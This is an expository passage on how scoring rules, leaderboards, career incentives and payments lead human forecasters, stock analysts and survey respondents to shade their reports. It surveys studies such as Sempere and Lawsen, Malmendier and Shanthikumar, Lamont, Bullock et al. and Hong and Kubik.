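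Sempere and Lawsen examined Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. Good Judgment Open is the public site from which Good Judgment recruits new superforecasters, and CSET-Foretell specialised in technology and security. They found that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used an improper score, even without prizes. Both platforms averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open, so if a question due to run for a year resolved after two weeks, the score covered only those two weeks.

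Suppose that an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks and otherwise cannot happen, although the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. Her expected score is

0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

If the event doesn't happen, her first two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score, so an excessive q does her little harm. The best report is 74%, which gives an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for an honest 10%. Even a perfectly patient forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of an early event, so this problem differs from the impatience that Hoga and Lehmann studied. Sempere and Lawsen found a pattern of this kind in a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high. They doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately,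 and a single question can't show whether forecasters were responding to the scoring rule or made an honest mistake.

The flaw also affected the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem at the time but other participants voted against fixing it. The contest was still fair because everyone faced the same rule, but the rule rewarded some exaggeration as well as accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was small and that the Good Judgment Project would have won anyway. They report that the superforecasters' in-house platform uses a proper scoring rule.

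A contest can remove this flaw by setting the weight of each day in advance, based on the question's scheduled length. Metaculus changed its treatment of early resolutions in *New scoring system* (2016), and its *Scores FAQ* explains that the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close now count as zeros in the average. As a result, people who correctly predict an early event often get a surprisingly small score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a ranking that still multiplies a forecaster's advantage over the crowd by the percentage of "possible days" on which they had an active forecast. This ranking still has the flaw if possible days stop at an early resolution.

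Sempere and Lawsen's other main complaint was that rewarding people for beating one another discourages them from sharing information. Among Metaculus's top ten forecasters, the share of questions on which they left a comment ranged from 0.7% to 60%, with a median of 9%. Writing comments is also tedious, so the low figures alone are weak evidence of this effect. But one top-ten forecaster said they had commented less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that sharing put them at a disadvantage.

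Metaculus now awards medals for comments that other users upvote, according to its *Medals FAQ*. The medals give forecasters a reason to write comments, but they still lose ground in the accuracy rankings when a rival uses their research. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the crowd's combined forecast. That would reward sharing, but the organiser could not set the total prize money in advance.

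### Choosing questions and timing updates

Forecasters on a platform that ranks people by average Brier score can raise their rank by skipping hard questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 who wants to rank higher should answer only questions with a probability below 20% or above 80%. Any question between those would be expected to worsen the average, even if the forecaster knew its exact probability.

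Ranking people by their total advantage over other forecasters has the opposite effect, encouraging them to answer every question. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the copier scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the subject. Metaculus's old points system also rewarded volume, and one of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster there, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months purely by copying.

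Metaculus replaced its points in late 2023. Its main measure of relative accuracy is now the Peer score, an idea it credits to Sempere. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the scores of everyone else on the same question. If everyone gives the same answer to an easy question, they all get zero, so collecting easy questions no longer helps. Copying the crowd still earns a positive score on average, because the crowd's forecast is better than most of the individual forecasts. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

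How a platform combines Peer scores across questions also affects who ranks highest. When Metaculus first ranked users by their average Peer score, the leaders were people who had been lucky on fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus settled on adding scores of zero to the records of people who had answered few questions. Since 2024, it has also weighted each question by how long the person had a forecast standing, so joining late no longer lowers a good forecaster's average.

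Peer scores correct for the difficulty of a question but not for the skill of the other forecasters. If an event has a 60% chance and everyone else says 80%, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Peer score of about 10. If everyone else says 62%, the same forecast has an expected score below 0.1. Forecasters can therefore raise their average by looking for questions the crowd has badly wrong and avoiding those it has nearly right. Finding the crowd's mistakes takes some skill, but it is a different skill from forecasting whatever a client asks about.

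Frequent updating also raises a forecaster's rank on Metaculus, because the platform averages scores over the life of a question. Metaculus sometimes uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at one moment, usually when the platform reveals the crowd's forecast. Spot scores remove the reward for later updates, though people who research harder before that moment will still do better.

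Early resolutions can distort a leaderboard even when each question uses a proper scoring rule. Metaculus gives the example of ten questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving yes this week and otherwise resolve no in five years. Someone who predicts 99% on all ten will probably have about five successes and no failures next week, because the failures take five years to appear. Metaculus therefore counts each question toward the leaderboard for the period in which it was originally due to end.

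Scoring a forecast when its question resolves doesn't discourage misreporting if the forecaster expects to have left by then. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top CSET-Foretell forecaster on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company. He said a "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" would take about five years to resolve, by which time he probably wouldn't care about his score.

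### Reading a leaderboard

Tournament prizes on Metaculus still favour boldness slightly. Since March 2024, each person's share of the prize money has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, or zero if the total is negative. According to Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, a post explaining the choice, the old formula gave the winner 41% of the money on average across past tournaments, and the new one would have given 21%. If a forecaster has a total of T and scores x on one more question, the square becomes

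(T + x)² = T² + 2Tx + x²

The middle term rewards a higher expected score, and therefore honest forecasting, while the last term rewards large swings in either direction. With T = 600 and x = 20, the middle term is 24,000 and the last is 400, so the gain from gambling is tiny. The last term dominates for someone whose total is near zero. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

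The number of questions matters just as much to someone reading the results. Suppose ten gamblers answer 0% or 100% at random on questions that are really coin tosses, while the experts correctly say 50% and score 0.25. With five questions, the chance that at least one gambler beats every expert is 87%. With 20 questions it is about 6%, and with 50 it is below 0.2%. Related questions separate skill from luck less well than the same number of independent ones, which is a concern for any ranking built on a single subject, including the one in the 2025 AI forecasting survey.

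First place in a short contest is weak evidence of skill, and the winner may not have believed the forecasts they submitted. A high place over a hundred or more varied questions, under a proper scoring rule, is good evidence that someone was more accurate than the other entrants, though some of that accuracy may come from spending hours on updates or choosing questions well. The number of contests a person entered also matters, since people can advertise their best results and leave out the others. Metaculus says it would like forecasters to put their medals on their résumés. The more employers value those medals, the more a forecaster gains by competing for rank instead of accuracy.

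## The same forecaster before different audiences and payoffs

When a forecaster gives two audiences different numbers on the same day, the difference is evidence of shading that no accuracy score can provide. Suppose Daniel's newsletter gives a drug a 40% chance of approval, and that evening he tells his sister, who is thinking of buying shares, that the chance is 30%. His skill and information are the same both times, so the gap must come from what he gains by each statement. Researchers rarely hear such private forecasts, so they look for forecasters who publish different kinds of forecast for different readers, compare signed forecasts with anonymous ones, or change the payoff themselves.

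### Stock analysts with two kinds of reader

Stock analysts usually publish both a recommendation, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and a forecast of the company's earnings per share. Their recommendations are too favourable on average, especially when the analyst's bank has underwritten the company's shares (helped sell them to investors). The analyst may be trying to please the company and win business for the bank. But she may also sincerely overrate the company, since banks prefer to underwrite companies their staff admire.

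Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, separated these explanations by comparing each analyst's recommendation and earnings forecast for the same company. They first used stock exchange records from 1993 to 2002 to see how investors responded to each. Small traders, mostly individuals, took recommendations literally, while large traders, mostly institutions, discounted them as inflated. Large traders bought when an analyst raised an earnings forecast and sold when she lowered it, while small traders bought in both cases.

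An inflated recommendation therefore attracts orders from small investors and does little to put off institutions, while an inflated earnings forecast brings no such benefit. Company managers add to this difference because they like favourable recommendations but, shortly before announcing results, prefer low earnings forecasts that they can beat.

A simplified model shows why sincere optimism should leave a different pattern. Let o be the amount by which an analyst sincerely overrates a company, compared with other analysts, and k the strength of her incentive to please its managers. Then

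recommendation optimism = o + k

forecast optimism = o − k

If analysts differ only in o, those with the most favourable recommendations will also have the highest earnings forecasts. If they differ only in k, those analysts will have the lowest forecasts. When o and k vary independently, the covariance between optimism in recommendations and optimism in forecasts is the variance of o minus the variance of k, so it is negative only if incentives vary more than beliefs do. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore treat a negative relationship as evidence of shading but draw no conclusion from a positive one, because large differences in belief could make the relationship positive even with a good deal of shading.

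Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data cover about 2,500 companies from February 1994 to December 2002. They call an analyst affiliated if her bank had led or co-led the company's first share offering in the past five years, or a later offering in the past two. Among companies with a recent offering, affiliated analysts gave an average recommendation of 4.02 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 from unaffiliated analysts. Affiliated analysts were above the consensus in 56% of their recommendations, and unaffiliated analysts in 48%. Yet the affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were 7 cents a share lower on average. Their forecasts were also significantly lower relative to the consensus after adjustment for timing.

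Affiliated analysts also waited 81 days longer than others before downgrading a "strong buy" and 51 days longer before changing a "buy", but they updated their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed.

Averages like these could still reflect different analysts covering different companies. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore matched each earnings forecast from the 80 days before the annual results with the same analyst's current recommendation for that company. Among affiliated analysts, more favourable recommendations went with lower earnings forecasts (p = 0.03 in a one-tailed test). Among unaffiliated analysts, the relationship was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

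An analyst might sincerely expect poor earnings this year and rapid growth later, which would justify both a low earnings forecast and a "buy" recommendation. If affiliated analysts held this view more often than other analysts, they should forecast faster long-term growth. An earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), reports no significant difference between the two groups' long-term growth forecasts. That counts against the sincere explanation, though such forecasts are vague and a rather noisy measure of analysts' beliefs.

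The test is better at detecting shading than at measuring it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also built two measures of distortion for individual analysts, and their estimates of the share of unaffiliated analysts who distort strongly ranged from 44% to 76%. Analysts who distorted tended to keep doing so, so an investor could use the past gap between an analyst's recommendations and forecasts to decide how far to trust her next "buy".

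Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who combined high recommendations with low earnings forecasts were less accurate about those companies, but that doing so helped them keep their position or avoid demotion the following year. A researcher who ranked these analysts by accuracy alone would underrate their skill.

### Why forecasters herd or stand out

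Economists who forecast growth or inflation usually publish one number for everybody. Those who want a good reputation may shift that number towards the consensus or away from it, depending on which helps more.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein model two managers who make investment decisions one after the other and care only about looking able. Able managers tend to receive similar signals, because their signals are close to the truth, while poor managers receive unrelated noise. Agreement therefore looks like a sign of ability, even if both managers turn out to be wrong. In equilibrium the second manager ignores her own information and copies the first, so an observer learns no more from both decisions than from the first alone.

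Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, study forecasters who report at the same time, so none can copy another. They compare two motives, the first of which is the wish to look well informed. In the earlier growth example, this motive led a forecaster with an honest forecast of 3% to report 2.5%. Once the audience expects this shading, she can credibly convey that her signal was above the public expectation, but not how far above.

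The second motive is to win a contest in which everyone with exactly the right forecast shares the prize. Most forecasts lie near the public expectation, so a forecaster who is right far from it shares the prize with fewer people. Moving slightly away from the honest forecast barely lowers the chance of being right, because a bell curve is flat at its peak, but it immediately reduces the expected number of sharers. Marinovic and colleagues show that in equilibrium each forecaster gives her private signal a weight α that solves

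να² + τα − τ = 0

where ν and τ are the precisions of the public expectation and the private signal. When both equal one, α is about 0.62, compared with an honest weight of 0.5. With a public expectation of 2% and a signal of 4%, the forecaster now reports 3.24%.

Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives, using θ for the importance of reputation relative to the contest. With both precisions still equal to one, the forecaster reports 3.24% when θ is 0, the honest 3% when θ is 0.25, and 2.73% when θ is 0.5. As θ approaches 1, her report approaches the public 2% and conveys almost nothing of what she knows. A forecaster's record can therefore look honest because two strong incentives cancel out, and a change in either one would make her start shading her reports.

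Marinovic and colleagues estimated the balance using 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. The economists appeared to give their private signals a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 they would have given them if reporting honestly. The estimated importance of reputation was close to zero. This suggests exaggeration rather than herding, but the method treats the public expectation as the same every year, even though everyone's expectation falls when a recession is clearly under way. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the years are independent and that sincere overconfidence would produce the same result.

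Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati tested whether stock analysts exaggerate how far their earnings forecasts differ from the consensus. If an analyst reports her honest median, the actual result should be below it half the time, whether she is above or below the consensus. If she exaggerates, her above-consensus forecasts will be too high more than half the time. According to Marinovic and colleagues, the test found exaggeration. They also cite evidence of herding in analysts' recommendations, so the same profession may herd in one kind of output and exaggerate in another.

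In a laboratory, researchers can control both what forecasters know and what they gain. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had participants report to evaluators who judged how well informed they were. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and a participant gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. If the tip is "no", the event still has a 63% chance, so she will probably look better informed if she claims the tip was "yes". If the event had started at 50%, the same tip would lower its chance to 30%, and she would do better to report it honestly. Participants did tell the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, as the standard theory predicts, but they also behaved in ways it doesn't predict.

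### Economists by employer and career stage

*Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Ehrbeck and Waldmann, 1996) tested the reputational explanation. Forecasters who made larger revisions also made larger errors, so those who wanted to look able should have revised too little. Instead they revised too much, and their forecasts tended to be too high after they raised them and too low after they lowered them. Marinovic and colleagues accept that these results cast doubt on reputation as the cause of the bias.

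A desire for publicity fits the pattern better. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that regular users of forecasts follow accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. People with identical beliefs then publish different forecasts, as in Ruth's contest, so a spread of forecasts need not reflect disagreement. If ten economists all give growth a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%, and those who are right share one prize, then in equilibrium five forecast 2%, three forecast 3% and two forecast 1%.

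Laster and colleagues predict that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. Twenty years of US growth forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* supported this prediction. The consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many economists regularly departed from it, and independent forecasters departed further than those at banks and industrial companies. But forecasters were not randomly assigned to employers, and economists with unusual opinions may be more likely to work alone.

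In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont used the *Business Week* survey to follow economists through their careers. As they became older and more established, their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, their growth forecasts moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus with every ten years of experience, a large change for a quantity that is often only 2% or 3%. If they had strayed from the consensus because they had better private information, their forecasts should have become more accurate.

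The average hides a difference between economists who stayed with one employer, whose forecasts changed little, and the 11 who founded consulting firms bearing their own names, whose forecasts became much more extreme. This difference is better evidence about incentives than the effect of age is. Lamont attributes it to firm owners' greater need for publicity. Following the same people over time removes lasting differences in ability and temperament, but their beliefs could still have changed, since someone who starts a firm may have recently become more confident in her own judgement. The sample of 11 founders is also too small to settle the matter.

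The age pattern is disputed. Younger stock analysts do seem to stay closer to the consensus, as Marinovic and colleagues note, and one theory is that they are unsure of their own ability. A rival theory predicts the reverse, that the young exaggerate to prove their talent and the old are reluctant to admit earlier mistakes. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia Fed's survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists did not become more extreme with age either, although they showed signs of the publicity motive.

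Tetlock found a related pattern in the predictions he collected for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. The better known among them tended to be less accurate. This correlation across people could have several causes. Journalists may prefer confident guests with a simple story, who would have forecast badly even without media attention. Fame may also make people overconfident or leave them less time to read. Tetlock did not publish individual experts' names with their scores, so a bold answer to his questions could not win anyone publicity. To show that fame itself lowers accuracy, he would have needed to compare the same experts before and after they became famous, ideally using similar experts who stayed obscure as a comparison group.

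### Named and anonymous surveys

*Business Week* printed names and the Philadelphia survey does not, which is one possible reason Lamont and Stark disagree. Stark argues that a difference in method between the two surveys can account for both results. The difference in naming can't explain the *Wall Street Journal* panel as easily, because the newspaper also prints names.

The Philadelphia survey identifies forecasters only by code number, which lets researchers follow each one over time. Marinovic and colleagues quote Croushore's 1993 explanation that anonymity lets economists report what they really believe without fearing the consequences of an error. Readers also can't hire or quote a forecaster whose name they don't know. If a group of economists gave honest answers in the survey and slanted ones in public, the difference would measure how much they slanted their public forecasts.

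But anonymity may not change the forecast. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send the anonymous survey whatever they have already prepared for publication. Preparing a second forecast takes work, and the survey's editor, who knows who sent what, could notice that an economist says 3% in private and 4% in print. If Daniel submits his newsletter's 40% to an anonymous survey, the two answers will match and a researcher may wrongly conclude that he is honest.

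Some incentives remain when forecasts are anonymous, even if forecasters write a new answer. The organisers usually keep people on the panel only if their long-term accuracy is satisfactory. An economist whose bank gains from optimism may still want to raise the published average. Anonymity can also reduce effort because nobody gets credit for a good forecast, so an anonymous forecast could be more honest than the named one but less accurate.

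Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were more widely spread than those in *Business Week*, and they suggest that the anonymous forecasters may exaggerate more. It is just as plausible that forecasters who stay close to the consensus in public feel free to leave it in private, as Croushore expected. The two surveys also have different members. Marinovic and colleagues propose matching the people who take part in both, which would at least remove that difference.

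Evidence about how forecasters respond to news weakens the case that they exaggerate mostly to impress an audience. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically revise too far, much as Ehrbeck and Waldmann had. Their data include the anonymous Philadelphia survey, where readers can't reward a forecaster for boldness because they don't know who made each forecast. Some of the exaggeration in named forecasts is therefore probably sincere, but this is uncertain because forecasters tend to submit their published numbers to anonymous surveys.

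### Paying partisans for correct answers

In all these cases except the laboratory test, somebody other than the researcher decided who faced which incentive. Political scientists have assigned incentives at random in surveys, using factual questions on which supporters of different parties disagree. For example, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton. They may believe it, or they may say it because they enjoy criticising a Democrat and face no penalty for a wrong answer.

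In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber offered some respondents small payments for correct answers. The gap between the parties' answers shrank by about 55% in their first experiment and about 60% in the second. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", it shrank by about 80%. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna asked national samples about the state of the economy, offering some people money for accuracy and showing others only a message asking them to be accurate. Both treatments significantly narrowed the gap. Respondents could ignore the message without losing money, so its effect suggests that, without it, many respondents treated the questions as requests for an opinion.

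A small model shows how payment works and why "don't know" matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a respondent gets a pleasure worth e from giving the one that flatters her party. She believes that this answer is correct with probability p, and a correct answer pays w. The party's answer is worth e + wp to her and the other answer is worth w(1 − p), so she abandons her party's answer only if

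w(1 − 2p) > e

If e is 5 cents and w is a dollar, she switches when p is below 47.5%. Without payment, she gives her party's answer whatever she believes. If she has no idea and puts p at 50%, the dollar doesn't change her answer, because the party's answer is worth 55 cents to her and the other answer is worth 50. Paying her 60 cents to say "don't know" does change it. Much of the gap that remains when researchers pay only for correct answers may therefore come from people who know nothing about the question and give their party's answer out of loyalty.

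Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf between the parties may be more illusory than real. That follows if payment changes only what people report, but payment may also make them think. Offered a dollar, a respondent who has never considered whether unemployment rose last year may recall news reports or friends who found work, and form a belief she did not hold when the question appeared. Prior and colleagues allow for this, since their hypothesis covers people who could have worked out the less flattering answer as well as those who already knew it. On this account, some of the gap was sincere because respondents were not hiding a different belief, but they had thought so little about the question that a dollar was enough to make them reconsider and change their minds.

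Payment can also replace one kind of shading with another. A respondent who distrusts official statistics will still give the official unemployment figure if she expects the researchers to mark it as correct, so her paid answer reflects her belief about the answer key. Someone who still gives her party's answer when paid may believe it, or may value loyalty more than the money. The amount by which payment narrows the gap can therefore overstate or understate how much of the gap was shading.

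Asking similar questions again after the payments end would help distinguish these explanations. If payment made people think and change their minds, their new answers should mostly persist. If it changed only what they were willing to say, they should go back to giving their party's answers. Respondents might stick to their paid answers to look consistent, so the test would need a delay and perhaps a different interviewer.

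Randomly assigning payments isolates their effect more cleanly than any comparison of employers or surveys can. But it works best on questions whose answers the researchers already know, because someone asked about the economy in 2040 has little reason to change her answer for a dollar she may collect in fourteen years.

### Recovering a belief from two reports

All these designs compare reports made under different incentives. If someone's belief stays the same while her shading changes from s₁ to s₂, then

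first report − second report = s₁ − s₂

The belief cancels, so the difference between the forecasts shows how much the incentive matters but not what the person believes. To recover the belief, a researcher needs either a setting without shading or a good estimate of how large the shading is.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar don't observe analysts in a setting where they have no reason to shade their answers. If affiliated analysts shade recommendations up and earnings forecasts down, their sincere opinion lies somewhere between the two, but a "strong buy" and a forecast of $1.37 a share aren't on a common scale, so we can't locate it. Anonymous surveys would provide that setting if forecasters took the trouble to write a separate, honest answer. Lamont's founders allow a direct comparison over time, but their beliefs may have changed between the two sets of forecasts. The payment experiments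 take only minutes to reduce the reward for shading, but may also change the belief.

A researcher could combine the strengths of these designs by asking economists for a confidential forecast on the day they publish one, and offering half of them, chosen at random, a substantial payment under a proper scoring rule. If the public and confidential numbers differed only in the paid half, that would show that confidentiality alone had not produced candour. The researcher could then ask how long each person had spent on the confidential forecast and what new evidence they had consulted, to get some idea of how much of the gap came from new thinking.

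## Wall Street analysts before and after a change of employer

Researchers can hold lasting ability constant by following a forecaster from one employer to the next. Most of this evidence comes from stock analysts. They publish thousands of earnings forecasts, companies usually report the actual earnings within a year or so, and the commercial database I/B/E/S records which brokerage house employed the analyst when each forecast was made. Hong and Kubik (2003) report in *Analyzing the Analysts* that about 14% of analysts changed houses each year between 1983 and 2000.

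### The before-and-after estimator

The usual method fits an equation to a large set of forecasts by movers and non-movers:

error = person + question + date + β × new employer + noise

The person term measures how much worse or better than average a forecaster usually does. The question term measures how hard a question is for everybody, and the date term covers whatever changes for everybody over time, such as news. "New employer" equals 1 for forecasts made after a move and 0 otherwise, so β is the change in error that accompanies a move, after adjusting for the other terms.

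Suppose Ruth changes employer, and her average Brier score goes from 0.16 in the year before to 0.20 in the year after. Forecasters who stayed in their jobs and answered the same questions went from 0.15 to 0.18. Ruth was 0.01 worse than they were before she moved, so if the move had no effect she should have scored 0.19 afterwards. The estimated effect is the remaining 0.01:

β = (0.20 − 0.16) − (0.18 − 0.15) = 0.01

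This is a difference-in-differences estimate. It attributes three quarters of the decline in Ruth's score to harder questions, which is correct only if her score would have worsened by 0.03, like everyone else's, had she stayed.

An effect of 0.01 is too small to detect in practice from one person's record. If the gap between Ruth's score and the others' varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need about 3,500 questions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They therefore pool hundreds or thousands of people who changed employers.

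To look for bias instead of inaccuracy, they replace the score with the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. When a mover and a non-mover answer the same question, the outcome cancels:

(mover's forecast − outcome) − (non-mover's forecast − outcome) = mover's forecast − non-mover's forecast

A researcher can therefore measure how a forecaster shifts relative to others before anyone knows the outcome, which makes the method usable for AI timelines. The method doesn't show which forecaster is right, and β still combines changes in belief, shading and effort.

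### Which analysts move

The estimator works best when job moves are unrelated to how someone has been forecasting, but on Wall Street the two are closely related. Hong and Kubik used forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses to study moves between the ten most prestigious houses and the rest. They ranked each analyst's accuracy against that of others covering the same companies and averaged the ranks over three years. The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62% more likely than others to move from a top house to a lesser one, and the most accurate tenth were 52% more likely to move up.

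Optimistic analysts also fared better. After adjustment for accuracy, the tenth of analysts who most often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at lesser houses moved up in a given year, so a 90% increase raises the chance to roughly 5%. For analysts who covered many companies their house had underwritten, accuracy seemed to matter less and optimism more for avoiding demotion, though both estimates are imprecise.

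These figures are evidence of a reward for high forecasts, like the one Daniel gets from his newsletter. They don't show that any analyst inflates forecasts to earn it, because a sincerely optimistic analyst would benefit just as much.

Analysts who change employers are a selected group, so regression to the mean is a problem for any before-and-after comparison. Analysts newly promoted to prestigious employers probably owe part of their good records to luck, so their accuracy should fall in the new job even if the job has no effect on them. Analysts who stay put did not, as a group, have the same good luck, so subtracting their change in accuracy doesn't remove the fall. A researcher who overlooked this would conclude that prestigious employers make analysts less accurate and, by the same reasoning, that demotion makes them more accurate.

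A before-and-after study also misses analysts who leave the profession, because they have no later forecasts to compare. Reforms followed the scandals over biased research around 2000. The share of investment banks' star analysts who left rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards, according to research published by the Cato Institute.

### Bias before the move

An analyst who hopes to work for a company she covers has a reason to flatter it, which can change her forecasts before she moves. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, studied analysts who went to work for a company they had covered. In their last year as analysts, they were more optimistic than their peers about their future employer and more pessimistic about other companies. They stopped publishing forecasts when they took the job, so all the evidence comes from before the move.

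The contrast between companies rules out a general change of mood, which would have raised all the forecasts. Lourie also checked whether companies hire the analysts whose forecasts about them are most accurate. According to Business Insider, the analysts they hired were less accurate than others on average. Analysts who spent at least a year in another job before joining the company showed no change in their final year as analysts, which suggests that the prospect of an imminent job offer matters.

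But an analyst who comes to admire one company more than its rivals may, for that reason, both write favourable reports about it and apply for a job there. Her optimism would then be sincere, even though it appeared just before the move. Lourie accepts that innocent explanations remain possible.

The evidence is also weaker for earnings forecasts than for recommendations and target prices. The published article lists earnings forecasts among the outputs that analysts biased, but Horton, Serafeim and Wu describe a 2014 version as finding no systematic bias in them. They say that version did find more favourable recommendations and higher target prices for the future employer. Inflating a target price is less risky for an analyst than inflating an earnings forecast, because the company never announces a correct target price to compare it with.

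Outsiders cannot easily tell when such a conflict of interest begins. US rules required analysts to disclose any material conflict. The 2014 version of *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* describes a search that found no disclosures in hundreds of reports by analysts who later joined companies they covered.

In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) looked for the same motive in analysts who might never change employers. Many banks employ their own stock analysts, so an analyst who covers banks is often writing about possible employers. They studied 228 analysts outside the top brokerage houses who, between 1999 and 2006, forecast earnings both for banks with research departments and for companies without one. Their equation includes a term for each analyst, so it compares forecasts by the same person.

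An analyst's first forecast of the year was 9% more optimistic for possible employers than for other companies, and her last forecast was 22.6% more pessimistic. Both percentages are relative to the average error of analysts at top houses. If those analysts' forecasts were 10 cents a share too high on average, 9% would be slightly less than one cent. The switch to pessimism suits company managers, who prefer low forecasts just before they announce results. Sincere admiration for a bank could explain the early optimism, but it would not normally turn into pessimism within months. Averaging all of a year's forecasts could hide the bias, because the early and late distortions would partly cancel.

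The late pessimism is less certain than the other half of the result because it is significant only at the 10% level. Dividing the error by the share price makes it significant at the 1% level, but only after adjustment for other differences. In the raw averages on that measure, the last forecasts for possible employers were more optimistic.

A legal settlement in 2003 separated banks' research from their investment banking, and banks then cut many research jobs. Analysts' bias towards possible employers grew stronger afterwards. Horton and colleagues had said in advance that the bias might grow or shrink, because scarcer jobs could make analysts keener to please a future employer or more afraid of upsetting their current clients. The increase therefore supports their explanation less than if they had predicted it.

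Among 468 analysts who changed brokerage houses, those whose last forecasts were pessimistic about possible employers were more likely to move to a higher-status house. Pessimism about other companies was not linked to such moves. The data listed houses only by code, so nobody could check whether analysts joined the particular banks they had pleased with low forecasts.

This makes an analyst's last year in her old job an unreliable baseline for a before-and-after comparison. Suppose her forecasts for a company are usually 1 cent higher than her peers'. In the year before she changes jobs they are 4 cents higher, and they stay 4 cents higher afterwards. Comparing the last year in the old job with the first in the new one gives an effect of zero, although her forecasts in both years are 3 cents above their usual level relative to her peers'. If her forecasts instead return to 1 cent above her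 peers' once she has the job, the same comparison gives −3 cents. In that case the prospect of the job created the bias and getting the job removed the reason for it, but the comparison would wrongly suggest that the new employer made her more cautious.

Leaving out the months before the move works only if the researcher knows when the analyst began to want the job. Estimating a separate effect for each year before the move is safer, because it shows whether her forecasts were already drifting away from those of her peers. Using older forecasts as the baseline also has a drawback, since her knowledge and workload will also have changed over five years.

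### Forced moves

When a brokerage house closes, good and bad analysts alike lose their jobs, and most had no particular future employer to please beforehand. Nguyen, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Experience of a Job Loss and Analysts' Subsequent Performance*, studied analysts who found work at another house after a closure. These analysts' forecasts became less accurate, more pessimistic than their peers', and lower than actual earnings.

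This pessimism is the opposite of the optimism that Lourie found towards a future employer, and its cause may not be an incentive. Nguyen's earlier doctoral thesis, *The Determinants of Financial Analysts' Performance* (2019), examines closures between 2004 and 2016 and attributes the pessimism to the psychological effects of losing a job, such as lower self-esteem. If that is right, β measures a change in sincere belief. But an analyst who has just been through a closure also has more reason to please managers with forecasts they can beat. Comparing early and late forecasts would help to distinguish the two explanations, because low spirits should lower both, while a wish to please managers should mainly lower the late ones.

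When a firm closes, much of the selection in who leaves a job is removed, but selection in who finds another is unaffected because the study covers only analysts whom another firm chose to hire. Firms also seldom close without warning, so some analysts will have spent their last months looking for work or working with a shrinking research budget.

Planned and forced moves therefore need separate estimates. If planned moves raise forecasts by 3 cents and forced moves lower them by 3 cents, the average change is zero in a sample with equal numbers of each. If three quarters of the moves are planned, the average is a rise of 1.5 cents, which is wrong for both groups.

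### New surroundings

Even analysts with no reason to skew their forecasts have to learn new systems and get to know new colleagues after changing employer, which leaves less time for research. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after a move, with no significant effect on their accuracy. Nguyen's thesis tests the same question in detail, using 37,692 forecasts from the year before and the year after a move.

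The thesis counts a forecast as bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Relative to non-movers, movers' probability of issuing a bold forecast fell from 70.7% to 64.5%. They also dropped about 9 points on a 100-point scale of how early analysts publish, and revised their forecasts less often.

A study that measured only accuracy would miss this change, because an analyst who copies the consensus adds less information of her own but remains almost as accurate. In Nguyen's data, share prices reacted about 8% to 11% less to an analyst's forecasts after the analyst changed employers.

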